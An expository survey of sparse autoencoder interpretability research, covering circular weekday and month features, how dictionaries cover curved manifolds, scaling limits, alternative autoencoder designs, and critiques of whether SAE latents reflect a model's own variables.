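A feature is **irreducible** if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition. A circle fails the independence condition under any rotation, because fixing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one.

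Real activations rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, so it is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a straight line. If three equally common dog breeds form a triangle, a line through two corners contains two-thirds of the points. If the days of the week form a regular heptagon, the best line contains only two of the seven days, or 29 percent. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

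An activation vector is then a sum of features that can each have several coordinates:

h = Σ Vᵢ fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is a short list of coordinates for feature i, and the matrix Vᵢ places them in the activation space. Different features occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces. This version of the hypothesis still treats an activation as a sparse sum of features, and drops only the requirement that each feature have a single direction. Engels and colleagues call their circles "non-linear" only in the sense that each needs more than one direction, since each circle still lies in a flat plane.

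### Looking for circles in a dictionary

Engels and colleagues argue that no single latent can represent a circle, but a group of latents should reveal one. Two latents could span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active most of the time, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE is more likely to learn many latents that point to different parts of the plane, and neighbouring latents will have high cosine similarity.

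To find features that need more than one direction, Engels and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. They also used spectral clustering. They then rebuilt the activation vectors from one cluster's latents at a time and examined the leading principal components, the directions in which the rebuilt vectors vary most.

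In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in circular order in one of three clusters. The weekdays and months also appeared in circular order in Mistral 7B. The first principal component mostly reflected how strongly the cluster was active, and the circle appeared in the second and third, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

The two scores narrow the search but aren't enough to identify meaningful features on their own. Engels and colleagues had already picked out the three GPT-2 clusters by eye. When they ranked 1,000 clusters by a combination of the scores, the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They don't know why they found so few meaningful shapes. Some high-scoring clusters may have a meaning that nobody has recognised, other features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may be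 few such features.

### The weekday circle at work

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". There were 49 weekday questions and 144 month questions. The table gives the number of correct answers:

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
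| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic. Llama and Mistral also failed when the same sums appeared as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

The researchers then changed the day inside the model. They took the activation vectors for the weekday token, kept the five leading principal components and fitted a linear map that sends day number a to the point

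(cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7)

To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the vector to Thursday's point on this circle and set the part of the vector outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. In the early layers of Llama and Mistral, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about Thursday. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the question.

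A linear map fitted to only seven days in five dimensions can place them near a circle even if the model arranges them differently. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Mistral with the plane from their SAE cluster, which they had found without weekday labels. They measured the original answer's score minus the new answer's score, so a negative number means the change worked. At layer 8, the average was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the fitted circle. At layer 6, the SAE plane still worked (−2.32), but the circle fitted at layer 8 failed (0.03).

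They also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answers suggested that it uses the point's angle to determine the day. In a later layer, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday, so the model can also use positions between the days.

These results show that the plane contains enough information to steer the answer. The intervention averaged away any other copy of the day, so the model may still use one when it runs normally.

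### Two sources of a circle

GPT-2's failure at the arithmetic shows that a model can have a circle without using it for arithmetic. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues distinguish two ways such a shape can arise, presence-coding and value-coding. With presence-coding, the model stores separate features such as "this word is January", and their arrangement follows which words occur together, as in the bag-of-words network. With value-coding, the model stores a number it needs, such as a coordinate or the sine and cosine of an angle. Plotting two such numbers against each other produces a map or a circle even if nothing in the data co-occurs.

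To produce value-coding without co-occurrence, Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on the 1,000 largest cities in the United States. Given two cities, the network had to say in which quadrant one lay from the other, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once in the training and test data combined, so no two cities were correlated. Linear probes could nevertheless read the coordinates of cities left out of the fit with an R² of 0.98. The researchers then tested the accuracy of this network, and of another trained on modular addition, after removing parts of the embeddings:

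| Part of the embedding kept | City directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding subspace | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except that subspace | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The first network can do most of its task with two coordinates, but without them it does no better than guessing among four quadrants. This is strong evidence that it computes with the coordinates, though there is little else to learn from the task. A language model is trained on text that also mentions nearby cities together, so both explanations can apply to the same map.

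Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work out how far co-occurrence alone can go. They begin with word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from a table of how strongly words are associated:

M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

where P(i, j) is how often words i and j appear near each other. Suppose the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January is to March as June is to August. Each row of the twelve-by-twelve table for the months is then the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines, and these models learn the leading eigenvectors. A month at position x, with the year running from −1 to 1, therefore has the coordinates

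a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …

The first pair traces a circle, and later pairs add faster, smaller oscillations. If the association falls off exponentially with the interval, the size of the nth pair, aₙ, is proportional to 1/√(1 + (πσn)²), where σ measures how far the association reaches. With σ = 1, the second pair is about half as large as the first, and the third pair is about one-third as large as the first. The same theory predicts an open, rippled curve for historical years, which don't wrap around. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

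The circle doesn't require months to appear together. Karkada and colleagues took a table of associations among 25,000 words in Wikipedia and deleted those between pairs of months. The months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings, though the test left out "May" because it has other meanings. Associations with seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" are enough to place each month. This weakens the objection that a single token names at most one month, since many of the words around it also carry information about the season. However, the proofs cover only word embeddings, and language models can adapt a word's vector to its context. When a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the circle improved from layer to layer.

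The ripples may help a model tell neighbouring numbers apart. To break lines at a fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies this counting task. In Karkada and colleagues' summary of such work, the counts lie along a compact, rippled curve, and the model uses its shape to decide when to insert a line break. A curve that bends into additional dimensions can keep neighbouring counts further apart than a short straight line would, without making the vectors much longer.

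Karkada and colleagues also show that a linear probe can recover a position from the first few sines and cosines. For positions along a line, their bound on the squared error falls roughly in proportion to the number of components used. A probe can therefore easily read a year from activations that reflect only co-occurrence. This is a problem for Prieto and colleagues' formal definition of value-coding, which requires only that a probe can read the number linearly. Showing that a model computes with the number requires an intervention, as in the weekday experiments. The most natural account of the weekday circles is that the statistics of text can produce them in GPT-2, and that more capable models have learned to do arithmetic with them.

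### How a dictionary covers a curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to such shapes inside an SAE. The shapes are **manifolds**, curved, low-dimensional structures on which the representations of a varying quantity lie. Bhalla and colleagues say the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

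In one study, researchers collected activation vectors from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B by varying one quantity in a set of texts, such as the temperature in "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside". The vectors for temperatures and ages followed a line, those for days a circle and those for years a helix. Colours formed a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface with hue varying around the bowl. To steer along a manifold, the researchers divided its values into bins, averaged the vectors in each bin and moved a prompt's vector in small steps from one average to the next. As they moved along the temperature manifold, the model's top-ranked description changed smoothly from words like "freezing" to words like "burning". Showing that the curvature itself matters would require comparing this path, which stayed close to the curve, with a straight path between the two extremes.

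An SAE can cover a manifold compactly or in pieces. Take a circle of radius 1 with its centre at (2, 2), and two latents that point along the axes. Their strengths at angle θ are

2 + cos θ and 2 + sin θ

Both latents always have positive activations, so the same two reconstruct every point. This is called **subspace capture**, in which a small, fixed group of latents spans the subspace containing the manifold and is active at every point on it. The group needs one latent per dimension of the subspace, so a circle needs two latents even though a single angle describes each of its points.

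An SAE can instead give each region of the manifold its own latents, as the brain's place cells do when each fires in a particular part of a room. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and distinguish a clean form, **shattering**, from a redundant one, **dilution**:

| Regime | Latents for the whole manifold | Latents active at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about as many as the subspace has dimensions | all of them |
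| Shattering | many | one or a few, with little overlap between regions |
| Dilution | many | a subset that overlaps heavily with its neighbours |

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from good reconstruction if the dictionary contains a suitable group of k latents and no two of the dictionary's directions have a cosine above 1/(2k − 1). The classical theorem on sparse signals has the same condition, which is just as hard to meet here. The proof also assumes that an ideal search, rather than the SAE's encoder, computes the code. The result therefore gives little reason to expect capture in practice, though it does identify conditions under which capture is possible.

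To see which regime training produces, the researchers built 48 artificial manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, with six variants of each. They placed the manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space and made each data point the sum of points from four of them. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active. Capture was best at around four active latents. With fewer, the SAE split each manifold across unrelated groups, and with more, it used many redundant latents at each point. Even the best setting was a compromise, because four circles alone span eight dimensions, so four active latents can't capture all the manifolds in a typical data point.

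Bhalla and colleagues trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Llama activations from 500 million tokens. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the researchers analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. If an SAE had captured a circle, two or three latents would have been enough. On average, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the dimension of the manifold's subspace, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the SAEs didn't achieve compact capture and were in the dilution regime.

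For example, Bhalla and colleagues plotted the strength of each latent for years against the year, a graph neuroscientists call a tuning curve. Some latents were active once every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others were active throughout a particular decade. A year such as 1987 activates a latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s.

Representing years with separate latents for the decade and the last digit counts as fragmentation by the standard of capture, but it takes few latents. Twenty for the decade and ten for the last digit can identify 200 years, and a person can state what each one means. Latents can therefore be interpretable even when they don't capture a manifold compactly. These latents correspond more closely to how people write years than to the passage of time.

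Weekdays came closer to shattering. The researchers sampled points throughout the space around the weekday circle and recorded which latent was most active at each. The days had separate regions. The TopK SAE divided the space by angle, and the L1 SAE divided it along straight lines.

### Finding the latents that belong together

If several latents share a manifold, an analyst needs a way to group them. Raw co-activation can mislead. Latents for brackets and for indented lines may often be active together only because both are active on code. Bhalla and colleagues therefore turn to the **Ising model**, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Write sᵢ = 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

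p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The **coupling** Jᵢⱼ measures the link between latents i and j that remains once the activity of all the others is known. In the example, if a third latent marks code and fully explains why the other two coincide, the coupling between those two is zero.

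The sign of the couplings indicates how the SAE covers the manifold. Captured manifolds produce positive couplings, because the whole group is active together. Shattered manifolds produce negative couplings, because when a latent for Monday is active, one for Tuesday is not. Dilution produces both, which makes the groups harder to find. The method therefore groups latents by the size of their couplings and ignores the sign.

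Negative couplings are hard to detect when the latents are rare. Two weekday latents that are never active together look much like two unrelated latents, unless the sample contains many mentions of weekdays. The phi coefficient has the same limitation.

Bhalla and colleagues compared the couplings with four other measures: decoder cosine, the correlation between strengths, pointwise mutual information, and the probability that one latent is active given that another is. The couplings and the conditional probability separated the manifolds most clearly. Decoder cosine and the correlation between strengths failed to recover the groups. Cosine failed partly because latents that span a subspace together can be nearly orthogonal, and latents for distant parts of a curve need not point in similar directions.

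The comparison covered only three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) with three latents each, chosen with the help of labels. That makes nine pairs of latents within a manifold and 27 pairs across manifolds, too few to rank the measures in general. Conditional probability, a simpler measure, did about as well as the Ising model, so this test doesn't show that the Ising model's added complexity is necessary.

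The result can be reconciled with that of Engels and colleagues, who found the weekday circle by clustering cosines, because the two tests require different patterns of similarity. On an evenly spaced circle, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, while days three steps apart have a cosine of −0.90. A test that requires all pairs in a group to be similar therefore fails on this circle. Engels and colleagues' method can still succeed because it needs only a chain of similar neighbours to connect the whole group.

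Bhalla and colleagues also searched one BatchTopK SAE without labels. From the couplings, they recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one they had not been looking for, about measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. That last group is a hypothesis until someone tests whether the model uses it. The researchers describe this kind of search as possible but unreliable, and as a workaround until better tools exist.

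### Curvature and larger dictionaries

More latents can cover a curve with smaller pieces. How quickly this helps depends on the shape. Suppose an SAE approximates a circle of radius 1 by short straight segments. With seven segments, the circle departs from the nearest one by up to about 0.10, and with 14 by about 0.025, so doubling the number cuts the gap to a quarter. On a manifold with d dimensions, halving the width of every piece takes 2ᵈ times as many. The gap for n pieces therefore shrinks roughly as

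curvature × n^(−2/d)

For d = 10, doubling the number of pieces reduces the gap by only 13 percent.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for this kind of effect in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Following Gao and colleagues' work on GPT-4, they describe the reconstruction error at a given L0 by

error = A n^(−α) + B

where n is the number of latents, α is the rate of improvement and B is a floor that additional latents can't remove. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, too few to estimate a floor, so for those layers Zaher and colleagues set B to zero.

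The rate varied across layers. Larger dictionaries helped less in layers where the activations were more curved and had a higher intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways in which nearby vectors can vary). In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the rate between layers. Geometry changes gradually through the network, so depth could explain this correlation. To test this, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of consecutive layers, together with their neighbours. Curvature and intrinsic dimension still predicted the rates in those blocks, with an R² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other, and did better than any formula based on depth alone.

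Curvature and dimension are correlated in language models, so the researchers used 150 artificial manifolds to separate their effects. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the rate of improvement, and curvature for 9 percent. Dimension accounted for 23 percent of the variation in the error that remained with the largest dictionary, and curvature for 51 percent. The SAEs reconstructed completely flat shapes almost perfectly. These results agree with the rough formula above, in which dimension sets the exponent and curvature sets the size of the gap.

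The gap in the formula goes to zero as n grows, however, so the formula doesn't imply a permanent wall. Zaher and colleagues use "wall" only to mean an error that falls slowly over the sizes they could test. They could estimate a true floor at just three layers of each Gemma model. In both models, ranking the layers by floor gave the same order as ranking them by curvature or intrinsic dimension, but three layers fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The released SAEs of different sizes also had different training budgets, which may explain part of the pattern.

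Zaher and colleagues measured the shape of all the activations in a layer, whereas the weekday circle is the shape of a single concept. If many straight features switch on and off in different combinations, a method that examines small neighbourhoods may find curvature in the resulting cloud of activations. Curvature measured this way can predict how hard a layer is to reconstruct, but it does not show that the layer's individual features are curved.

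### Units built for curved shapes

One response is to change what a latent can detect. An ordinary latent measures how far a vector extends along one direction. A latent in a **bilinear autoencoder**, which Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) develop in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, adds up squared measurements along several:

zᵢ = Σ λⱼ(vⱼ·h)²

If v₁ and v₂ span the plane of the weekday circle and both weights λ are 1, every day gives

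cos²θ + sin²θ = 1

A single latent can therefore respond to all seven days equally, and projecting the vector onto v₁ and v₂ shows which day it is. A negative weight lets a latent respond to one direction and not another. The decoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of coordinates in h instead of h itself. Those products are the same for h and −h, so the method can't distinguish the two. This is useful when two opposite latents describe one variable, as many dense latents seem to, but it loses information when the sign matters.

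Dooms and colleagues report that multidimensional shapes are common in language models and that latents combining several squared directions reduced the reconstruction error. That error is measured on the products, so it isn't directly comparable with an ordinary SAE's. Their viewer for the language model Qwen 3.5 includes a latent for years and another for words connected with the United States, on which related words form visible clusters. These examples are hand-picked, so they illustrate what the method can find but are weaker evidence of how often it does so.

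**Block-sparse featurizers** make a smaller change by grouping latents into blocks and limiting the number of active blocks instead of active latents. A block of two latents could represent the weekday circle as (cos θ, sin θ) if their strengths can be negative. The whole block counts once towards the limit, so the limit no longer favours a separate latent for each day. The researcher has to choose the block sizes, although different concepts may need different numbers of dimensions. The demonstrations use vision models, so the method's value for language models is less certain.

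A third option describes the activation space by local regions, each marked by a point instead of a direction, and reconstructs an activation vector as a weighted average of nearby points. This suits a single curve, because points placed along it record its shape. It works badly when an activation vector is a sum of several features. Describing a weekday and a month together requires up to 84 points, one for each combination, but only 19 separate directions. Bhalla and colleagues prove that points placed on the combined shape generally can't lie close to the shape of either feature alone. They also trained SpaDE, a method of this kind, on Llama, and it explained only about 62 percent of the variance.

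### What many straight latents preserve

A dictionary of single directions doesn't destroy a manifold, as Bhalla and colleagues themselves point out, and this weakens the case for replacing ordinary SAEs. If an SAE reconstructs the activation vectors accurately, the reconstructed weekdays lie on nearly the same circle as the originals, however many latents it uses. Anyone who knows which latents to combine can recover the shape, as Engels and colleagues did with SAEs not designed for the purpose.

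The dictionary doesn't show how latents are grouped. It lists a latent for Monday and another for Tuesday without recording that they belong to one circle or that one comes after the other. An automated label for one of these latents can be accurate and still leave this out. The omission matters little for finding texts about Mondays, but a great deal for explaining how a model adds two days to Monday.

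Adjusting a single latent is also a poor way to move along a curve. Suppose each weekday has its own latent on a circle of radius 1, and someone tries to change Monday to Tuesday by adding Tuesday's direction at strength 1. The result points halfway between the two days and has length 1.8, well outside the circle. If the model uses the angle to determine the day, as Mistral seems to, the result fits both days equally well. Reaching Tuesday requires removing Monday's direction while adding Tuesday's, and a diluted manifold may require many more coordinated changes.

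## Whether the features belong to the model or to the method

An SAE can reconstruct the circle of weekdays without recording that its weekday latents belong together, so the organisation of a dictionary can differ from that of the activations. This raises a doubt about single latents too. A latent might be one of the variables the model computes with, or a convenient piece that the training method cut out of something larger. The argument that latents are the model's own variables has three premises:

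- **Reconstruction.** A few active latents at a time can rebuild activation vectors accurately.
- **Labels.** People and language models can describe many of the latents, and the descriptions predict when those latents will be active.
- **Comparison.** Latents do better on such tests than neurons or directions from simpler methods.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from these premises. The argument relies on the assumption that directions would be unlikely to pass all three tests unless they matched the variables the model uses. Critics can therefore challenge it by showing that a premise is false or by finding something else that passes the same tests.

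### The early comparisons

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues gave early evidence for the comparison premise in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They scored each latent's label by simulation, as the correlation between the activations predicted from the label and the real ones. A label for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and one for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19.

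Cunningham and colleagues compared the latents with the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal components (PCA) and the output of independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components that are as statistically independent as possible. In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than all the alternatives. By layer 4 they scored only about as well as ICA, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that late latents may be harder to describe because their role is to affect the output.

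They also tested whether changing latents could change a specific behaviour. Pythia-410M should complete "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". The researchers made a second version of the text with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the latents' strengths when the model ran on it. They then copied these strengths into the run on the original text, a few latents at a time, until the predictions resembled those for the second version. This took fewer and smaller changes with latents than with PCA directions. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. But the sparser dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately, so even after many changes they couldn't match the target predictions as closely.

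These results justified further work on SAEs, but the baselines were easy to beat. The random directions, for instance, had no trained encoder or decoder. SAEs' advantage over neurons may also be smaller than it first seemed. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues this for the units of the model's own feed-forward layers, and the study of subject-verb agreement in Llama found that neurons could isolate a behaviour about as compactly as SAE latents.

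### Retraining from a different seed

If an SAE finds variables that exist in the model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

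Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every latent exactly one partner and maximizes the average cosine. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. With about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

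Many of the unmatched latents, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, look meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label has a detection score of 0.87. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE is only about 0.1. On average, though, shared latents have better labels.

Perhaps the model has more features than a dictionary can hold, and each SAE learns a different selection. If so, training more SAEs should eventually produce a match for every latent. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of latents still appeared in only one SAE, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero. Larger dictionaries also overlapped less, although they have room for more of the features. A very long tail of rare features could still explain both results, because larger dictionaries would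 include more of the rare ones.

SAEs trained with an L1 penalty also overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This helps explain why earlier work found dictionaries more consistent across seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies found overlaps above 90 percent in GPT-2, but with smaller dictionaries and ReLU encoders. They also learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so some of the similarity between dictionaries for neighbouring layers may come from that.

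This experiment is consistent with all three premises, since each SAE can reconstruct activations well, have good labels and beat neurons. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because two dictionaries that share fewer than half their latents can't both be the complete list of the model's variables, and the usual tests don't show which is closer. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating an SAE as a useful way of dividing up activation space.

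### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Good labels are evidence of what a model has learned only if latents from an untrained model get worse ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions:

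- the saved weights from before training
- random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each matrix
- the same kind of random weights, but with the trained token embeddings left in place

As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so every occurrence of "dog" had a different vector.

They trained TopK SAEs on each version, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE and tested the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction was also broadly similar for trained and random weights. In the smallest models the trained version did better, as Bricken and colleagues had found for one-layer transformers.

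A random network can produce such latents because every occurrence of a token starts from the same vector, and a recognisable trace of that vector remains after the random layers. In one random version of Pythia-6.9B, a latent at layer 12 responded to "small" and another at layer 24 to "tasks". Labels for these latents are easy to write and can be correct, since the network does carry that information, but it has not been trained to use it.

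Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each latent. In the random networks, latents at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broad latents still had accurate labels. The experiment therefore weakens the labels premise most when the evidence is an average score. An accurate label is still better evidence that the model learned something when the latent responds to many different words, as a latent for economic development does.

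### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
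- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder vectors stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The probing test asks how well the single best latent separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and guessing scores 0.5. The editing test replaces some latent strengths on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. The table gives the results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160:

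| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Editing score | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Labels for the soft-frozen version predicted activity with 88 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but they use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches on all of them. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. Still, some of the gaps are small enough that they should worry users of SAEs. On probing, a dictionary of random directions scored only three percentage points below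 the trained SAE.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value r can be

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any learned direction at right angles to r. Its cosine with u is 0.6, about 29 standard deviations above chance. Its encoder is also free to learn, and the encoder determines when a latent is active, which is what the label test measures. The frozen encoder is a better control for labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

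Some of the editing results are not very informative, because an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines between 0.49 and 0.51, so none of them did much useful editing. The layer 12 result is more informative because the trained SAE worked there, and the soft-frozen version worked just as well.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial vectors whose true features they knew. The vectors had 100 dimensions and were built from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. The four types of SAE each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK found 43 percent of the features and the other three found only 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common ones. This is direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct vectors well without finding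 the correct directions. The recovery rates may not carry over to language models, because the artificial space is unusually crowded. Interference on an inactive feature has a standard deviation of about √20/10 = 0.45, more than twice the 0.21 for 100 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well early in training, before its decoder directions have moved far. In one JumpReLU run, the share of variance explained reached 0.80 after 5 percent of training, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder directions were still near their random starting values. Much of the early improvement may therefore come from learning which random directions to combine. Directions that stay near their starting values could also contribute to seed dependence. If two latents move towards the same feature but each keeps a cosine of 0.8 with an unrelated starting direction,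 their cosine with each other is only about 0.36. The latents that Paulo and Belrose found in both SAEs must have moved further from their starting directions.

### Which concepts an encoder can isolate

An SAE can also miss a variable because its encoder cannot isolate it. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), by Hindupur and colleagues, analyses this in terms of a latent's **receptive field**, the set of activation vectors on which it is active. The function σ replaces the list of pre-activations with the nearest list that obeys a constraint. ReLU requires that no number be negative, and TopK also requires that at most k numbers be above zero. The constraint determines which shapes a receptive field can have. A latent can respond to a single concept only if one of these shapes includes that concept and excludes the others, so choosing an SAE type amounts to assuming something about the shapes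 of concepts.

The receptive field of a ReLU latent is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out what such latents can separate. One latent can isolate a concept only if the concept's convex hull doesn't meet the convex hull of everything else. (A convex hull is the smallest region that contains a set of points and all the straight lines between them.)

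Suppose the model stores size along one line, with small objects at x = 1, medium ones at 2 and large ones at 3. A ReLU latent with pre-activation ax + c that is active only on medium objects would need

2a + c > 0, a + c ≤ 0, 3a + c ≤ 0

Adding the last two conditions and halving the result gives 2a + c ≤ 0, which contradicts the first. But three latents that compete can separate the sizes:

| Latent | Pre-activation | Small | Medium | Large |
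|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5 − 2x | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| M | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| L | 2x − 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

With ReLU, M is active on all three sizes. With TopK and k = 1, it is active only on medium objects, because S or L has a higher value on the others. With k = 2, M is again active on all three. The latent's meaning therefore depends on the activation function and k, even when the model stays the same.

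ReLU latents can identify medium objects in combination, for instance with one latent active above 1.5 and another active below 2.5. They can't identify "small or large" in this way, because the convex hull of that concept contains the medium point, so any set of ReLU latents that are all active at both ends is also active in the middle. TopK can identify it with a single latent. For example, suppose k = 2, the latent has a constant pre-activation of 2, and two other latents have pre-activations x + 0.5 and 4.5 − x. On medium objects, both of the others reach 2.5, so the first latent is inactive. At either end, only one of them exceeds 2, so the first latent is active. An observer might label this latent "extreme size" or dismiss it as polysemantic.

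These examples show what an encoder can represent, but training may not find such solutions. They still weaken the inference from a successful dictionary to the model's variables, because a concept may be missing from the dictionary because of the encoder. They also complicate the comparison premise, since one SAE may beat another only because its receptive fields suit the concepts in the test.

### What the latents leave out

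Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error an SAE makes when rebuilding an activation vector is systematic, so it matters more to the argument than noise would. A linear function of the original activation vector predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of its length. Larger SAEs also mostly reconstruct activations poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones.

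Some of the predictable error could be harmless. If an SAE made every reconstruction 10 percent too short, the error would be exactly a tenth of the activation vector and so perfectly predictable. Some could also come from directions that are active on nearly every token, which a sparse code represents badly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark suspect that the part no linear function predicts may be fundamentally different. Searching for a better code for each vector reduced that part only very slightly, so the limits of a one-pass encoder can't explain most of it. Using the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more.

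This weakens the reconstruction premise. A dictionary can explain most of the variance and still miss the same things every time. The experiments on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M showed that a model can depend heavily on what its SAEs leave out, so a dictionary may omit some of the model's variables.

### Comparing two models

If the features exist independently of any one SAE, models trained on similar text should have many of the same ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Junxuan Wang and colleagues that identifies corresponding latents in language models with different architectures. This is encouraging, but a latent that responds to the same text in two models may still relate differently to the other latents in each.

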